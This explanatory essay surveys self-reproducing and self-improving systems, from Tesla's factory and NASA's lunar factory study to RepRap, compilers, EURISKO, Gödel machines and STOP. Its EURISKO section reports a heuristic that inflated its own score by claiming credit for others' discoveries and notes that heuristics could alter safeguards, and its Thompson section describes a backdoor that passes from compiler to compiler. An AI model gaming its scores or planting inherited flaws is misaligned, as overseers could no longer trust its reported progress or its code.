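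Too much automation was one cause of the delay. Tesla had installed a complicated network of conveyors to bring parts to the line, but Musk told CBS in April 2018 that it had not worked and that the company had removed it. Robots also struggled to pick up fibreglass mats and place them on the battery pack, until engineers tested the car without the mats and found that it didn't need them. On 13 April Musk wrote that excessive automation was a mistake, and his own, and that "humans are underrated". In June Tesla added an assembly line with much less automation in a large tent beside the factory, and this line built about a fifth of the cars in the record week.

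### What "a hundred times harder" would measure

The record shows that production was very hard, but it doesn't support any particular figure for how many times harder it was than prototyping. Calculating one would require choosing a measure, such as engineering hours, money or time, then comparing the total for designing and building the prototypes with the total for designing the factory and bringing it to a steady rate. The answer would depend on whether suppliers' work counts and how finished a prototype has to be.

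Musk gave no such method, and no measurement appears to have been published. Tesla's accounts for 2017 show about $1.4 billion spent on research and development and $3.4 billion on buildings and equipment. Neither figure separates the Model 3 from other projects, or the design of the car from the design of the factory. His multiple is best read as an experienced manufacturer's impression.

The gap should be large because small failure rates add up over many steps. Suppose making a car takes 10,000 steps and each goes right 9,999 times in 10,000. Only about 37 per cent of cars would be made without a fault. To raise that to 99 per cent, each step could fail only about once in a million times. Engineers building a prototype can stop and fix each fault by hand, but a factory making 5,000 cars a week has to finish one every two minutes, even if it runs day and night. Faults add up in the same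 way over the many steps of making a chip.

The toolmakers had an easier problem in one respect, because their test of flatness did not depend on the accuracy of any tool and showed them where to scrape next. Tesla could inspect every part and every finished car, but it had to run the line to find out whether thousands of steps would keep working together. A fault at one step could also hide faults at later steps, which were waiting for parts.

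The next factory does seem to have been better. Tesla started building its Shanghai plant in January 2019 and delivered the plant's first cars that December. By Tesla's own figures, the plant cost about 65 per cent less per unit of capacity than its American production system for the Model 3. Lower building costs in China probably explain part of the saving, and some of the rest presumably came from what Tesla's engineers had learned in California.

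## The lunar factory study and the RepRap printer

In the summer of 1980, a team working for NASA, the American space agency, considered four missions, one of which was a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself. Eighteen educators and fifteen NASA engineers took part, according to *Report On The NASA/ASEE 1980 Summer Study On Advanced Automation* (Freitas, 1981).

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the study's full report, describes a plan to land one small factory on the Moon and have it make the rest from lunar soil. The Moon was appealing because launching anything from Earth is so expensive. The factory would start with rock and dust, unlike von Neumann's imaginary machine, which had a pool of finished parts.

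Von Neumann had warned against parts that are too capable. The report illustrates this with a row of robots, each complete except for a fuse. When a working robot puts a fuse into its neighbour, it has in a sense reproduced, but nearly all the complexity was already in the neighbour.

### A 100-tonne seed

The team called its first factory a seed. It would weigh 100 tonnes and unfold into a disc 120 metres across, with eight subsystems:

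| Subsystem | What it does | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder network | sends radio signals that help robots find their position | 1 |
| Paving robots | melt soil into slabs for the factory floor | 12 |
| Mining robots | dig, haul and level soil | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | extracts useful elements from the soil | 15.3–76.4 |
| Fabrication | casts and cuts parts | 0.1–20.4 |
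| Assembly | stores parts, joins them into machines and repairs them | 6.1–7.2 |
| Computer | controls the factory | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | supplies electricity from a roof of solar cells | 22 |

The total comes to between 63 and 146 tonnes. The fabrication estimate is the least certain, with a high figure about 150 times the low one. The team chose 100 tonnes as a trial value, partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much. It also assumed a replication time of one year. Freitas and Gilbreath describe the numbers as crude estimates meant to show that the idea could work in principle.

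The robots would spend the first working year unpacking the seed and laying the floor. After that, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components each year, enough for one copy. If every copy did the same, there would be 2^(*T*−1) factories after *T* working years.

| Working year | Factories, if each builds its own copy | Their output (tonnes a year) | Factories, if all build each copy together |
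|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 200 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 800 | 31 |
| 6 | 32 | 3,200 | 227 |
| 8 | 128 | 12,800 | 1,674 |
| 10 | 512 | 51,200 | 12,367 |

The last column assumes that *N* factories working together can build the next one in 1/*N* of a year. The time to reach *N* factories is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N* years, and their number multiplies by about 2.7 each year instead of doubling.

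Freitas and Gilbreath write that output could reach about a million tonnes a year in ten years. That figure depends on the faster kind of growth, which requires thousands of factories to share one building job without interfering with one another. Simple doubling gives about a twentieth as much. The ten years are working years, and the report's table counts each as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the Moon's two-week nights.

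Space also limits growth, because a factory surrounded by its own copies has no fresh soil next to it. According to one calculation for the study, square units packed on a flat surface could double for only four generations, one for each side, before growth slowed. The team thought transport routes between the units could overcome this limit.

### Matter, energy and information

The study divides closure into three kinds. Matter closure means the factory can make every material and part it contains. Engineers have to work towards this in rounds, because each part the factory can't make requires another machine, and the factory must then make that machine's parts too.

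Whether the rounds come to an end depends on an average. Suppose the factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires *k* new kinds on average. The full list is then

1,000 × (1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = 1,000 ÷ (1 − *k*), as long as *k* is below 1.

If *k* is 0.5, the list ends at 2,000 kinds of part. If it is 0.9, the list ends at 10,000, and if it is 1 or more, the list never ends.

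The team argued that the list must end, because all the world's machines contain a finite number of kinds of part. That is true, but it doesn't show that the list would fit into 100 tonnes. Industry on Earth already makes all its own machines, with people's help, but Freitas and Gilbreath accept that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

Rare chemical elements cause a similar difficulty. The team estimated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to build each kilogram of new factory. A design that uses only 18 elements needs 45 kilograms of soil, but one that uses the 84 elements American industry used in the 1970s needs nearly 3,000. In each case the team examined, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil would supply 90 per cent of the material. The last few per cent can therefore take ten to a thousand times as much soil.

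For this reason, the study suggests that it may be cheaper to send 5 to 10 per cent of each factory from Earth. It calls these imports "vitamin parts". Examples are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90 to 96 per cent closure was possible, but they covered plants that did not have to reproduce, so the figure may be too high for one that does.

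Energy closure means the factory can supply enough power, in the right form, to build its copy. The seed would need about 1.7 megawatts, although estimates range from 0.47 to 11.5. Its solar canopy would have to grow with the rest of the factory. A seed that could make everything except solar cells would produce a copy with no power.

Information closure means that the factory can direct all this work itself. The study estimated that the computer would need 272 billion bits of memory, or 34 gigabytes, which fits easily on a modern phone. Writing a program that can run the whole factory alone and deal with every breakdown would be harder than storing the instructions.

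The study also allowed for a factory that would make its own parts while people on Earth controlled its robots. A later plan, *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, starts with remotely operated machines that cannot yet reproduce. It estimates that landing as little as 12 tonnes of equipment over about 20 years could be enough to start an industry that gradually reaches full closure.

### Why 95 per cent closure is not nearly enough

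Suppose the lunar factory can make 95 of the 100 tonnes in each copy of itself, and rockets have to bring the other 5. Suppose also that rockets can deliver 20 tonnes a year, and the factories use the parts as they arrive.

| Working year | Factories, with unlimited imports | Imports needed that year (tonnes) | Factories, with 20 tonnes of imports a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
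| 3 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| 5 | 16 | 40 | 12 |
| 7 | 64 | 160 | 20 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,280 | 32 |

For the first few years, the rockets bring enough vitamin parts for every copy. Once there are eight factories, they can make their share of the parts for eight copies a year, but the rockets bring enough vitamin parts for only four. From then on, the number of factories grows by four a year, however fast the robots work.

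The number of new copies in a year is the smaller of *N* and *D* ÷ *v*, where *N* is the number of factories, *D* is the tonnage delivered and *v* is the tonnage each copy needs from outside. Raising closure from 95 to 97.5 per cent halves *v*, which allows eight new factories a year instead of four, but growth is still linear. If deliveries grew by 10 per cent a year, the number of factories would eventually grow at about that rate too.

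High closure is still very useful, because 20 tonnes of imports are enough to build 400 tonnes of factory. But it doesn't sustain exponential growth unless the supply of imports also grows exponentially. The same limit applies to any essential input that a loop cannot make for itself, including the chips that run AI models.

### From assembly to raw material

NASA's team proposed four phases of tests, each harder for the robot than the last. In Phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from ready-made parts, copies its program into the new robot and switches it on. The new robot then has to do the same. The team called this the Fertility Test, because a copy that works may still be unable to reproduce. In Phase B, the robot also makes other products. In Phase C, it gets only metal bars, sheets and ingots, and in Phase D, only soil and ore.

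Later experimenters achieved something close to the first part of Phase A. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) describes a robot from 2003 that assembled a copy of itself from ready-made subsystems in 135 seconds, though it needed three assembly stations. According to the paper, nobody had yet built a machine that could reproduce from raw materials without assistance.

Their own machine, the RepRap, had the opposite strengths. It could make many of its parts from raw plastic but could not put them together.

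### A printer that needs people

Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath, started the RepRap project in 2004. Almost every living thing depends on other species to survive and breed, so Bowyer saw little reason for a machine on Earth to reproduce alone. Jones and colleagues use an example from Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Red clover cannot reproduce without the humble-bee, but nobody says that it has no reproductive system. In the same way, people would help the RepRap reproduce, and it would print useful things for them in return, much as clover gives bees nectar.

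The printer works like this:

1. A computer divides a three-dimensional design into thin horizontal slices.
2. A motor pushes a plastic filament, 3 millimetres thick, into a heated chamber.
3. The plastic melts and comes out through a nozzle half a millimetre wide.
4. Belts move the machine along two horizontal axes as the nozzle draws the first slice.
5. Screws change the height, and the next layer sticks to the one below.

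The team chose this process partly because it suited reproduction. Other printers used lasers or ink-jet heads, which a RepRap probably could not make. Cutting parts out of metal would have required a heavy base to resist the force of the cutter.

The first production RepRap, Darwin, dates from May 2007, and a commercial machine printed its plastic parts. Darwin then printed all the plastic parts for a second RepRap except one that tightens a belt. The second machine made that part for itself in about 20 minutes, finishing on 29 May 2008. Jones and colleagues report that the second machine worked as well as the first.

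This was a success, but NASA's Fertility Test required much more than a single part. The second machine would have had to make the parts for a complete third one. People later used their RepRaps to print full sets of parts for others, and in November 2008 one owner in Canada sold a set for a case of beer.

The RepRap project found a good way to stop copies from getting worse. Each printer has adjusting screws, which its owner sets using measuring tools such as digital callipers. The printer's accuracy therefore depends on the callipers and the person using them, so it need not inherit its parent's errors. The callipers do the same job as the flat plate that Victorian toolmakers kept aside as a standard.

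### Was it 48 per cent or 13?

A RepRap printed 13 per cent of its own parts, or 48 per cent excluding nuts, bolts and washers. About 73 of every 100 parts were these fasteners, and the printer made about 13 of the other 27. Both percentages count a motor and a plastic bracket as one part each, although the motor is far harder to make.

The percentage can also rise without the printer becoming much more capable. Jones and colleagues point out that people could glue the machine together instead of bolting it. The printer would only have to make some small pegs to hold the parts in place while the glue set. Gluing would remove most of the parts the printer couldn't make, but it would make the machine harder to repair.

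Outside suppliers had to provide:

- the motors, electronics and wiring;
- the steel rods, belts and fasteners;
- the heating element and metal nozzle;
- the plastic filament and electricity;
- the computer that prepared the designs.

People also had to assemble, adjust and test the machine. Ed Sells's doctoral thesis, *Towards a self manufacturing rapid prototyping machine* (2009), described a future printer that would make 94 per cent of itself, but Sells thought it unlikely to make its motors, heating element or some of its electronics until the far future. The RepRap project later put the share at 70 per cent on its website and planned to print circuits next, though not the chips.

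The outside parts and assembly work mattered more than printing speed. The second version, Mendel, needed 1,110 millilitres of printed parts and printed 15 millilitres of plastic an hour. Running day and night, one printer could make a set in about three days, or more than 100 sets a year. But each set still needed motors, electronics and someone willing to assemble it.

There were four RepRaps at the start of 2008, and Jones and colleagues estimated that there were about 4,500 machines two and a half years later, so the number doubled roughly every three months. This growth does not measure self-reproduction, because the total includes similar machines that could not make many of their own parts, some of which companies sold as kits. The project could not tell how many of the 4,500 had come from another RepRap.

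### Who improved the RepRap?

Mendel was better than Darwin in several ways. It weighed 7 kilograms instead of 14 and had 5.6 litres of printing space instead of 3. Its materials cost €350 instead of €500, which probably helped it spread, since people had to buy them for every copy. But it was no faster or more accurate, and it printed the same 48 per cent of its parts.

People designed all these improvements. For example, the first device for feeding plastic into the nozzle used four pairs of wheels and was heavy and complicated. Vik Olliver, a member of the team, replaced the wheels with a single turning screw. After the team changed to a plastic that was easier to grip, it went back to a simpler wheel design with only one printed part. Olliver also tried a plastic made from plants, mainly for environmental reasons, and found that it stopped large parts from curling up as they cooled.

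The team published its designs under a licence that required anyone who distributed an improved version to share the changes. It hoped that RepRaps would evolve as dogs have under human breeders, with users proposing changes and others adopting the good ones. A RepRap could quickly print a redesigned part, so new ideas were easy to try, but its users had to think of the change and decide whether it worked.

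## Self-compiling compilers and the EURISKO program

RepRap owners had to buy motors and bolt every printer together, but a program can make a perfect copy of itself in a fraction of a second. If buying parts and assembling them were the main obstacles, self-improvement should be much easier for software than for machines. Compilers have been building new versions of themselves since around 1960. In the late 1970s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, went further and wrote EURISKO, a program that could revise its own rules for making discoveries.

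### Building a compiler with itself

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C. A processor can only run machine code, a series of numbers. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine code.

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so at first nothing can translate the compiler itself. One solution is to write a small compiler in another language, just good enough to translate a better one. Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT used a different solution for Lisp in 1962. They already had a Lisp interpreter, which carries out a program's instructions without translating the whole program first. They used it to run their new compiler, slowly, on the compiler's own source code. This produced a machine-code version of the compiler that no longer needed the interpreter.

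From then on, each version of a compiler can build the next. The standard way to build GCC, a widely used free compiler, has three stages and a check:

1. An existing compiler translates the new compiler's source code. The result is the stage 1 compiler.
2. Stage 1 translates the same source code again, which gives stage 2.
3. Stage 2 translates it once more, which gives stage 3.
4. The build compares stages 2 and 3, which must be identical apart from details such as time stamps.

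Stages 1 and 2 usually look different because different compilers produced them. But both are translations of the same source code, so they should turn the same input into the same output. Stage 1 compiles the source code into stage 2, and stage 2 compiles the same code into stage 3, so stages 2 and 3 should match. If they don't, there is a mistake somewhere, perhaps in the old compiler.

### Why the compiler speeds up only once

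Most compilers also optimise, which means that they look for ways to make the translated program run faster. For example, if a program repeats the same calculation a thousand times and always gets the same answer, the compiler can arrange for it to happen once. Suppose programmers add new optimisations that cut the running time of a typical program by 20 per cent. The compiler is itself a program, so it can benefit too:

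| Compiler | Built by | Its own machine code | Time to translate the compiler's source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | the old compiler | lacks the new optimisations | 10 minutes |
| Stage 2 | stage 1 | has them | 8 minutes |
| Stage 3 | stage 2 | has them | 8 minutes |

Stage 1 can apply the new optimisations to other programs, but it was not compiled with them itself, because the old compiler built it. Stage 1 then builds stage 2 with the new optimisations applied. Stage 3 and every later compiler are identical to stage 2. Mathematicians call this a fixed point, because repeating the process changes nothing.

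The process stops because a faster compiler only produces the same translation sooner. The optimisations are in the source code, and running faster adds no new ones. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires better machines to be better at designing machines. An optimising compiler builds a better successor but does not design it.

A faster compiler saves programmers a little time, which they could use to look for the next optimisation. But this loop depends on people, and saving two minutes makes little difference to someone who spends months on an idea. Programmers could also write a compiler that searches for faster machine code until a time limit runs out. A compiler that ran in 20 per cent less time could test 25 per cent more possibilities in the same period, so the compiler it produced might be faster still. The gains would probably shrink quickly, because the search would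 find the easiest improvements first.

### Thompson's hidden flaw

Comparing stages 2 and 3 is a good test of whether a compiler reproduces itself, but it cannot show that the compiler does what its source code describes. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why this matters in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture published in 1984.

He started with programs that print their own text and then gave a harmless example of inheritance. C programmers use short codes for characters that are hard to type, such as `\n` for a new line. Suppose they want to add `\v` for a vertical tab, character number 11. The compiler's source code has to include that number the first time. After building that compiler, they can change the source code to define `\v` as `\v` and use that compiler to build the new version. The number 11 is no longer in the source code, but every later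 compiler still gets it from the compiler that built it.

A deliberate flaw can pass down in the same way. Someone could alter a compiler so that it secretly weakens one program, such as the one that checks passwords, and also adds the same alterations to any new version of the compiler. After building the altered compiler once, they restore the original source code. The source code then shows nothing wrong, but each compiler still passes the flaw on to the next. Comparing stages 2 and 3 doesn't reveal the flaw, because both contain it and so they match.

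Thompson concluded that reading a program's source code is not enough to trust it if other people wrote the tools that built it. In 2005 the computer scientist David A. Wheeler described a way to check a suspect compiler. An unrelated compiler translates the suspect compiler's source code, and the resulting compiler translates the same source code again. If the suspect compiler is a faithful translation of its source code, the second result should be identical to the suspect compiler. The check relies on exact, repeatable translation, so it would be hard to apply to flaws that AI models pass on to their successors.

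### From AM to EURISKO

Lenat wanted a program that could come up with new ideas. His first attempt was AM, short for Automated Mathematician, which became his doctoral project in 1976. He gave it 115 basic concepts about sets (collections of objects) and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to look for examples of a new concept, and another was to study the inverse of any interesting operation.

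*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), an article based partly on an interview with Lenat, reports that AM developed addition and then multiplication from its concepts about sets. It found divisors by inverting multiplication, and a heuristic about extreme cases led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. But after about 200 discoveries AM began to run out of useful ideas and produced concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of useful concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent.

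Lenat suspected that AM's heuristics, written for sets, did not suit the arithmetic it was now exploring. He added some new ones by hand, and the share of useful concepts rose slightly. He designed EURISKO to find new heuristics on its own.

In 1983 Lenat, in *EURISKO*, described how the program stores each concept as a record with labelled entries, called slots. The record for a weapon in a game has slots for the type of weapon and for its worth, on a scale up to 1,000. A heuristic has the same kind of record, so one heuristic can work on another just as it would on a weapon. One run went like this:

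1. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times.
2. Another heuristic suggested making any frequently successful operation more general, and this applied to H12.
3. H12 began with a quick check of several conditions joined by "and". EURISKO made a new version with "or", so that meeting any one of the conditions was enough.
4. The new version passed the quick check much more often, but it turned out to be useful no more often than before.
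5. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would each have prevented the mistake. The ones that lasted included a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic.

This small improvement makes EURISKO slightly better at improving itself, because it is less likely to waste time on bad changes to its own heuristics. Such improvements take a lot of work to find. Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept, because the program may have to create a dozen new concepts to see whether the heuristic helps.

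Deeper changes went badly. Lenat also made the program's main control code editable, but every attempt EURISKO made to rewrite it led to bugs.

EURISKO had a little more success changing details of its own code. Lisp has two tests for whether two things are the same, a quick one and a slower, more thorough one. EURISKO found that the quick test was a special case of the thorough one and replaced the thorough test with the quick one in parts of its code. Most of these replacements caused errors, but a few changes to its code were improvements. Speed gains of this kind are like the compiler's, since a faster EURISKO would still have had the same heuristics.

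### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO became well known for designing fleets for Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each player in the national tournament had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on up to 100 spaceships. Designing a ship involved about 50 choices, such as armour, engines and weapons. With ten options for each choice, there would be 10^50 possible designs. The battles needed little tactical skill, so the better fleet usually won.

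Lenat started the program with a conventional fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO made random changes to the design and simulated battles between the old and new fleets. After each battle, it wrote several rules that could each explain why the winner's design was better. It tested the rules on records of earlier battles and then on new fleets that followed one rule but broke the others. The surviving rules guided the next changes. According to Johnson, EURISKO simulated about 10,000 battles.

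EURISKO's fleet for the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left EURISKO with 81 ships and its opponent with 15. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships and its opponent had one. EURISKO won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

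Lenat acknowledged that the fleet did so well because the program had found loopholes in the rules, and that few of its discoveries would apply to real navies. For example, a hit on the crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982. Lenat told Johnson that they released the final version only about a week before the tournament, and that EURISKO would have needed more time than that the year before. But the program had kept some general heuristics, including one that the best choice is usually close to an extreme without reaching it. It designed a very different fleet, mostly fast ships with no armour, and won again. According to Lenat, the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and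 won a third time, so he stopped competing.

The second win is the best evidence that EURISKO learned something that sped up its next search. This evidence is not conclusive, because by then Lenat had also learned a great deal about the game and was still working with the program.

### How much of the win was Lenat's?

Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the 1981 win and EURISKO 40 per cent. He had entered 146 Traveller concepts by hand and chosen the starting fleet. He also read the results after about every 12 hours of running time, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. Some of the mistakes he removed would have wasted a great deal of the program's time. By his account, EURISKO produced all the innovative designs and identified most of them as important.

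Lenat also helped at the tournament. His last opponent in 1981 also had heavily armoured ships, so the result was less certain. EURISKO's fleet included one tiny ship that was almost impossible to hit, an idea that came from a simulated battle in which only a lifeboat had survived. Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave this ship in front, repair the others behind it and in effect start again, as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

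The 60/40 split is Lenat's judgement, not a measurement. Measuring EURISKO's contribution would have required a long run without his help and fleets he designed without the program. He wrote that neither he nor EURISKO could have won alone, and nothing in his description suggests otherwise. Most of the evidence comes from Lenat, though others may now be able to check some of it, because *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that the programs have turned up in public archives.

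### A heuristic that took credit for others' discoveries

During one run, a new heuristic called H59 quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but could not see why it was so useful. He watched it closely and found that it did no useful work but added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a valuable discovery.

The worth score was supposed to show which heuristics EURISKO should rely on, but H59 had raised its own score without doing what the score was meant to measure. This was hard to prevent, because heuristics could change any part of the program, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it. People who build language-model agents that edit their own code also have to decide what the agents should not be able to change.

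The program can't improve code that is protected from changes. Without some protection, however, a rising score is very weak evidence that the program is getting better.

The tournaments tested EURISKO's fleets much more reliably. A fleet had to beat other people's fleets under the organisers' rules, so changing a number in EURISKO's memory would not have helped. The program could exploit those rules, as it did with the crews, but it could not rewrite them. Its heuristics for finding heuristics had no such outside test, and depended on Lenat's own reviews and on scores that the program kept itself.

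Another heuristic concluded that all heuristics written by EURISKO were terrible and should be deleted. That heuristic happened to be one of the first that EURISKO deleted, so the problem went away without Lenat's help.

### Why progress ran out

At first, Lenat thought AM had stopped making progress because it could not find new heuristics for the fields it discovered, so he built EURISKO to look for them. Finding heuristics proved much harder than finding mathematical concepts. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown based much of their explanation on how the programs represented their ideas.

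AM defined each concept with a short piece of Lisp code, which it changed to get new concepts. For example, its definition of a set of sets took only a couple of lines, and replacing "set" with "list" produced a meaningful new concept, a list of lists. This worked well because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so many useful mathematical ideas are short in Lisp and a small change often turns one into another.

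As AM ran, its definitions grew to half a page, and small changes to them mostly produced nonsense. Heuristics were harder to change successfully from the start, because each consisted of a condition and an action, many of which were more than a page of code. To illustrate roughly, suppose a change to one line has a 90 per cent chance of fitting with each of the other lines. It would fit with all of them 81 per cent of the time in a three-line piece of code, but only about 0.2 per cent of the time in a 60-line piece.

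Over six years, Lenat's team broke the conditions and actions into many small slots, each with its own purpose, such as printing a result at the end. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and EURISKO began to produce many more useful heuristics.

This solution was not enough on its own, because the heuristics also outgrew their slots. On average, EURISKO needed one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found, and it could sometimes invent these itself. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it produced 200 concepts that Lenat agreed were interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot. But it found no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. Lenat wondered whether mathematicians had already explored these fields too thoroughly, or whether the program's way of organising them was too rigid.

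People had also invented many of EURISKO's slots, so they were responsible for much of the gain in its ability to improve. Each new subject needed more work by hand. According to the EURISKO page on LessWrong, a discussion site, this led Lenat to start Cyc, a database of millions of everyday concepts and facts.

Other researchers doubted how much anyone could learn from these programs. In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complained that AM's methods were obscure despite its impressive results. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) noted that the automated super-mathematicians AM had seemed to promise never appeared, though he thought Lenat's attempts to explain AM's problems were unusual in a field where researchers tended to abandon projects after a few good examples.

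The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and then stopped. The same criticism applies to the 1984 diagnosis. Shorter pieces of code did come with better heuristics, but Lenat's team changed many other things over those six years. A direct test would have been to run EURISKO with the same heuristics in long and short form, for the same time and without Lenat's help, and count the useful results.

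## The Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine

EURISKO used scores to decide which heuristics to rely on, and one heuristic raised its own score without doing anything useful. A mathematical proof is much harder to game than a score. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite was worth making. Nobody has made such a program work on problems of a useful size. Most later self-improving programs, including the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, test their changes instead.

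### A program that waits for a proof

A Gödel machine starts with these parts:

- A problem solver does the machine's ordinary work, such as steering a robot. It can be any existing method, even a poor one.
- A list of axioms describes the computer, the machine's own starting code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and its goal.
- A proof searcher uses the axioms to look for proofs that a rewrite would be useful.
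- A separate area of memory holds the rewrite that the searcher is considering.

The axioms can describe the code that contains them for the same reason a quine can print its own source code. A rewrite can replace almost any part of the software, including the proof searcher and the axioms.

The goal is a formula, usually the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. Let *u*(switch) be that total if the machine makes the rewrite now, and *u*(wait) the total if it leaves its code alone and keeps searching. The machine makes the rewrite once it has proved that

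*u*(switch) > *u*(wait).

This rule is strict because the value of waiting includes the chance of finding a better rewrite. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected total from 100 to 110 but delete the proof searcher. If the searcher would otherwise find a rewrite worth 130, waiting is worth 130, so the machine cannot prove that switching is better as long as its axioms are true.

Schmidhuber calls any rewrite that passes this test "globally optimal". Here this means only that, if the axioms are consistent, making the rewrite serves the goal they specify better than waiting for whatever else the present searcher would find. A much better rewrite may exist that has no proof.

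A rewrite can also serve the goal without making the machine better at improving itself. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that gets its reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible. Such a machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and this would be the right choice under the rule.

### Why nobody has run one at a useful scale

The search for proofs can take far too long. Schmidhuber's searcher tries programs that generate proofs and gives longer ones a smaller share of the time. Suppose the shortest program that can prove a worthwhile rewrite has 30 instructions, each from a list of ten, and needs 1,000 steps to run. That program gets about one part in 10^30 of the time, so the search may need 10^33 steps. At a billion steps a second, that is more than two million times the age of the universe.

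Schmidhuber hoped the machine would find a way to speed up its own searcher. That is possible in principle, but the machine has to find the first proof using its slow initial searcher.

Many useful changes are also hard to describe in axioms. A new tool for running tests, for example, may help a language-model agent or make it perform worse, depending on what the model learned in training. Nobody knows how to describe that dependence precisely enough to prove anything about it. Schmidhuber points out that the axioms can include probabilities, and that the machine only has to prove which choice is better, not by how much. This works well for simple changes. Doubling the speed of a subroutine that the machine will use for years is clearly worth a few seconds of rewriting.

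Some true statements have no proof from a given list of axioms, so a Gödel machine has to ignore some real improvements. Schmidhuber replies that if a change can't be proved useful, people could not do much with it either. This is his weakest argument, because engineers routinely adopt changes after testing them, without proof. His own earlier self-modifying programs did the same, keeping a change if rewards came faster afterwards and undoing it if they did not.

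*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a workable Gödel machine was not feasible until powerful language-model agents arrived. The agents named after the Gödel machine lack its requirement for proof.

### The Löbian obstacle

A logical difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power. Suppose a parent program acts only on statements it can prove, and is about to build a child that works the same way from the same axioms. The parent cannot predict what the child will prove, so to justify building it, the parent would need a general proof that whatever the child proves is true.

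LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls a series of agents "tiling" if each agent builds another that is similar or slightly better. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed how a theorem the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 hinders such a series. They called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

The argument needs only Gödel's theorem that a consistent list of axioms cannot prove its own consistency. Let S be any statement, such as "this action is safe".

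1. Suppose the parent can prove "if S has a proof from my axioms, then S is true".
2. Add the assumption that S is false to the axioms. From this longer list, it follows that S has no proof from the original axioms.
3. A contradiction in the longer list would amount to a proof of S from the original axioms. Step 2 rules that out, so the longer list proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, only a contradictory list can do that. The longer list must therefore be contradictory.
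5. As step 3 pointed out, such a contradiction amounts to a proof of S from the original axioms.

The parent can therefore guarantee the child's proofs of S only if it can already prove S. That is little help when the child is supposed to discover things its parent has not. A parent that could guarantee every proof would also have to guarantee any proof of a false statement such as 0 = 1. By the same argument, it could then prove that 0 = 1, so its axioms would be inconsistent.

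The parent can give the guarantee if the child's axioms are weaker than its own. But each later generation then needs still weaker axioms, and eventually there are none left to remove. Myhill's machines instead gained an axiom in each generation, because none of them had to prove that the new axiom was true.

A Gödel machine can still make changes whose effects it can work out directly, such as replacing a subroutine with a faster one that gives the same answers. The obstacle matters when the value of a rewrite depends on what the new version will prove.

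Designers could partly get around this by keeping the logic and the rule for approving changes fixed and letting the machine improve everything else, though the fixed part would never improve. A reader who commented on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about research on tiling, suggested a fixed level of this kind and hoped that the rest of the system could still become very powerful.

Another option is to do without certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch some basic results for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. These results are theoretical and far from a guarantee about any real AI system.

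### STOP, an improver that improves itself

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) replaced proof with testing. Their improver is a short program that takes a piece of code, a way of scoring it and a language model. It prompts the model for several better versions of the code and returns the one with the highest score.

The improver is also a piece of code, so the team could run it on itself:

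1. The first improver asks the model for new versions of the improver.
2. Each new version tries to improve a solution to a test problem. The quality of the results is that version's score.
3. The version with the highest score becomes the improver for the next round.

The main test problem used strings of ten 0s and 1s. Each string had a label showing whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions was odd or even, but some labels were wrong. The solution had to predict the correct labels for new strings.

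With GPT-4, average accuracy started at about 61 per cent and rose over the first three rounds. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it started at 65 per cent and fell, and only three of the 25 runs gained at least 3 per cent. Accuracy also fell with Mixtral, another weaker model, but more slowly, because most of its changes were small and harmless.

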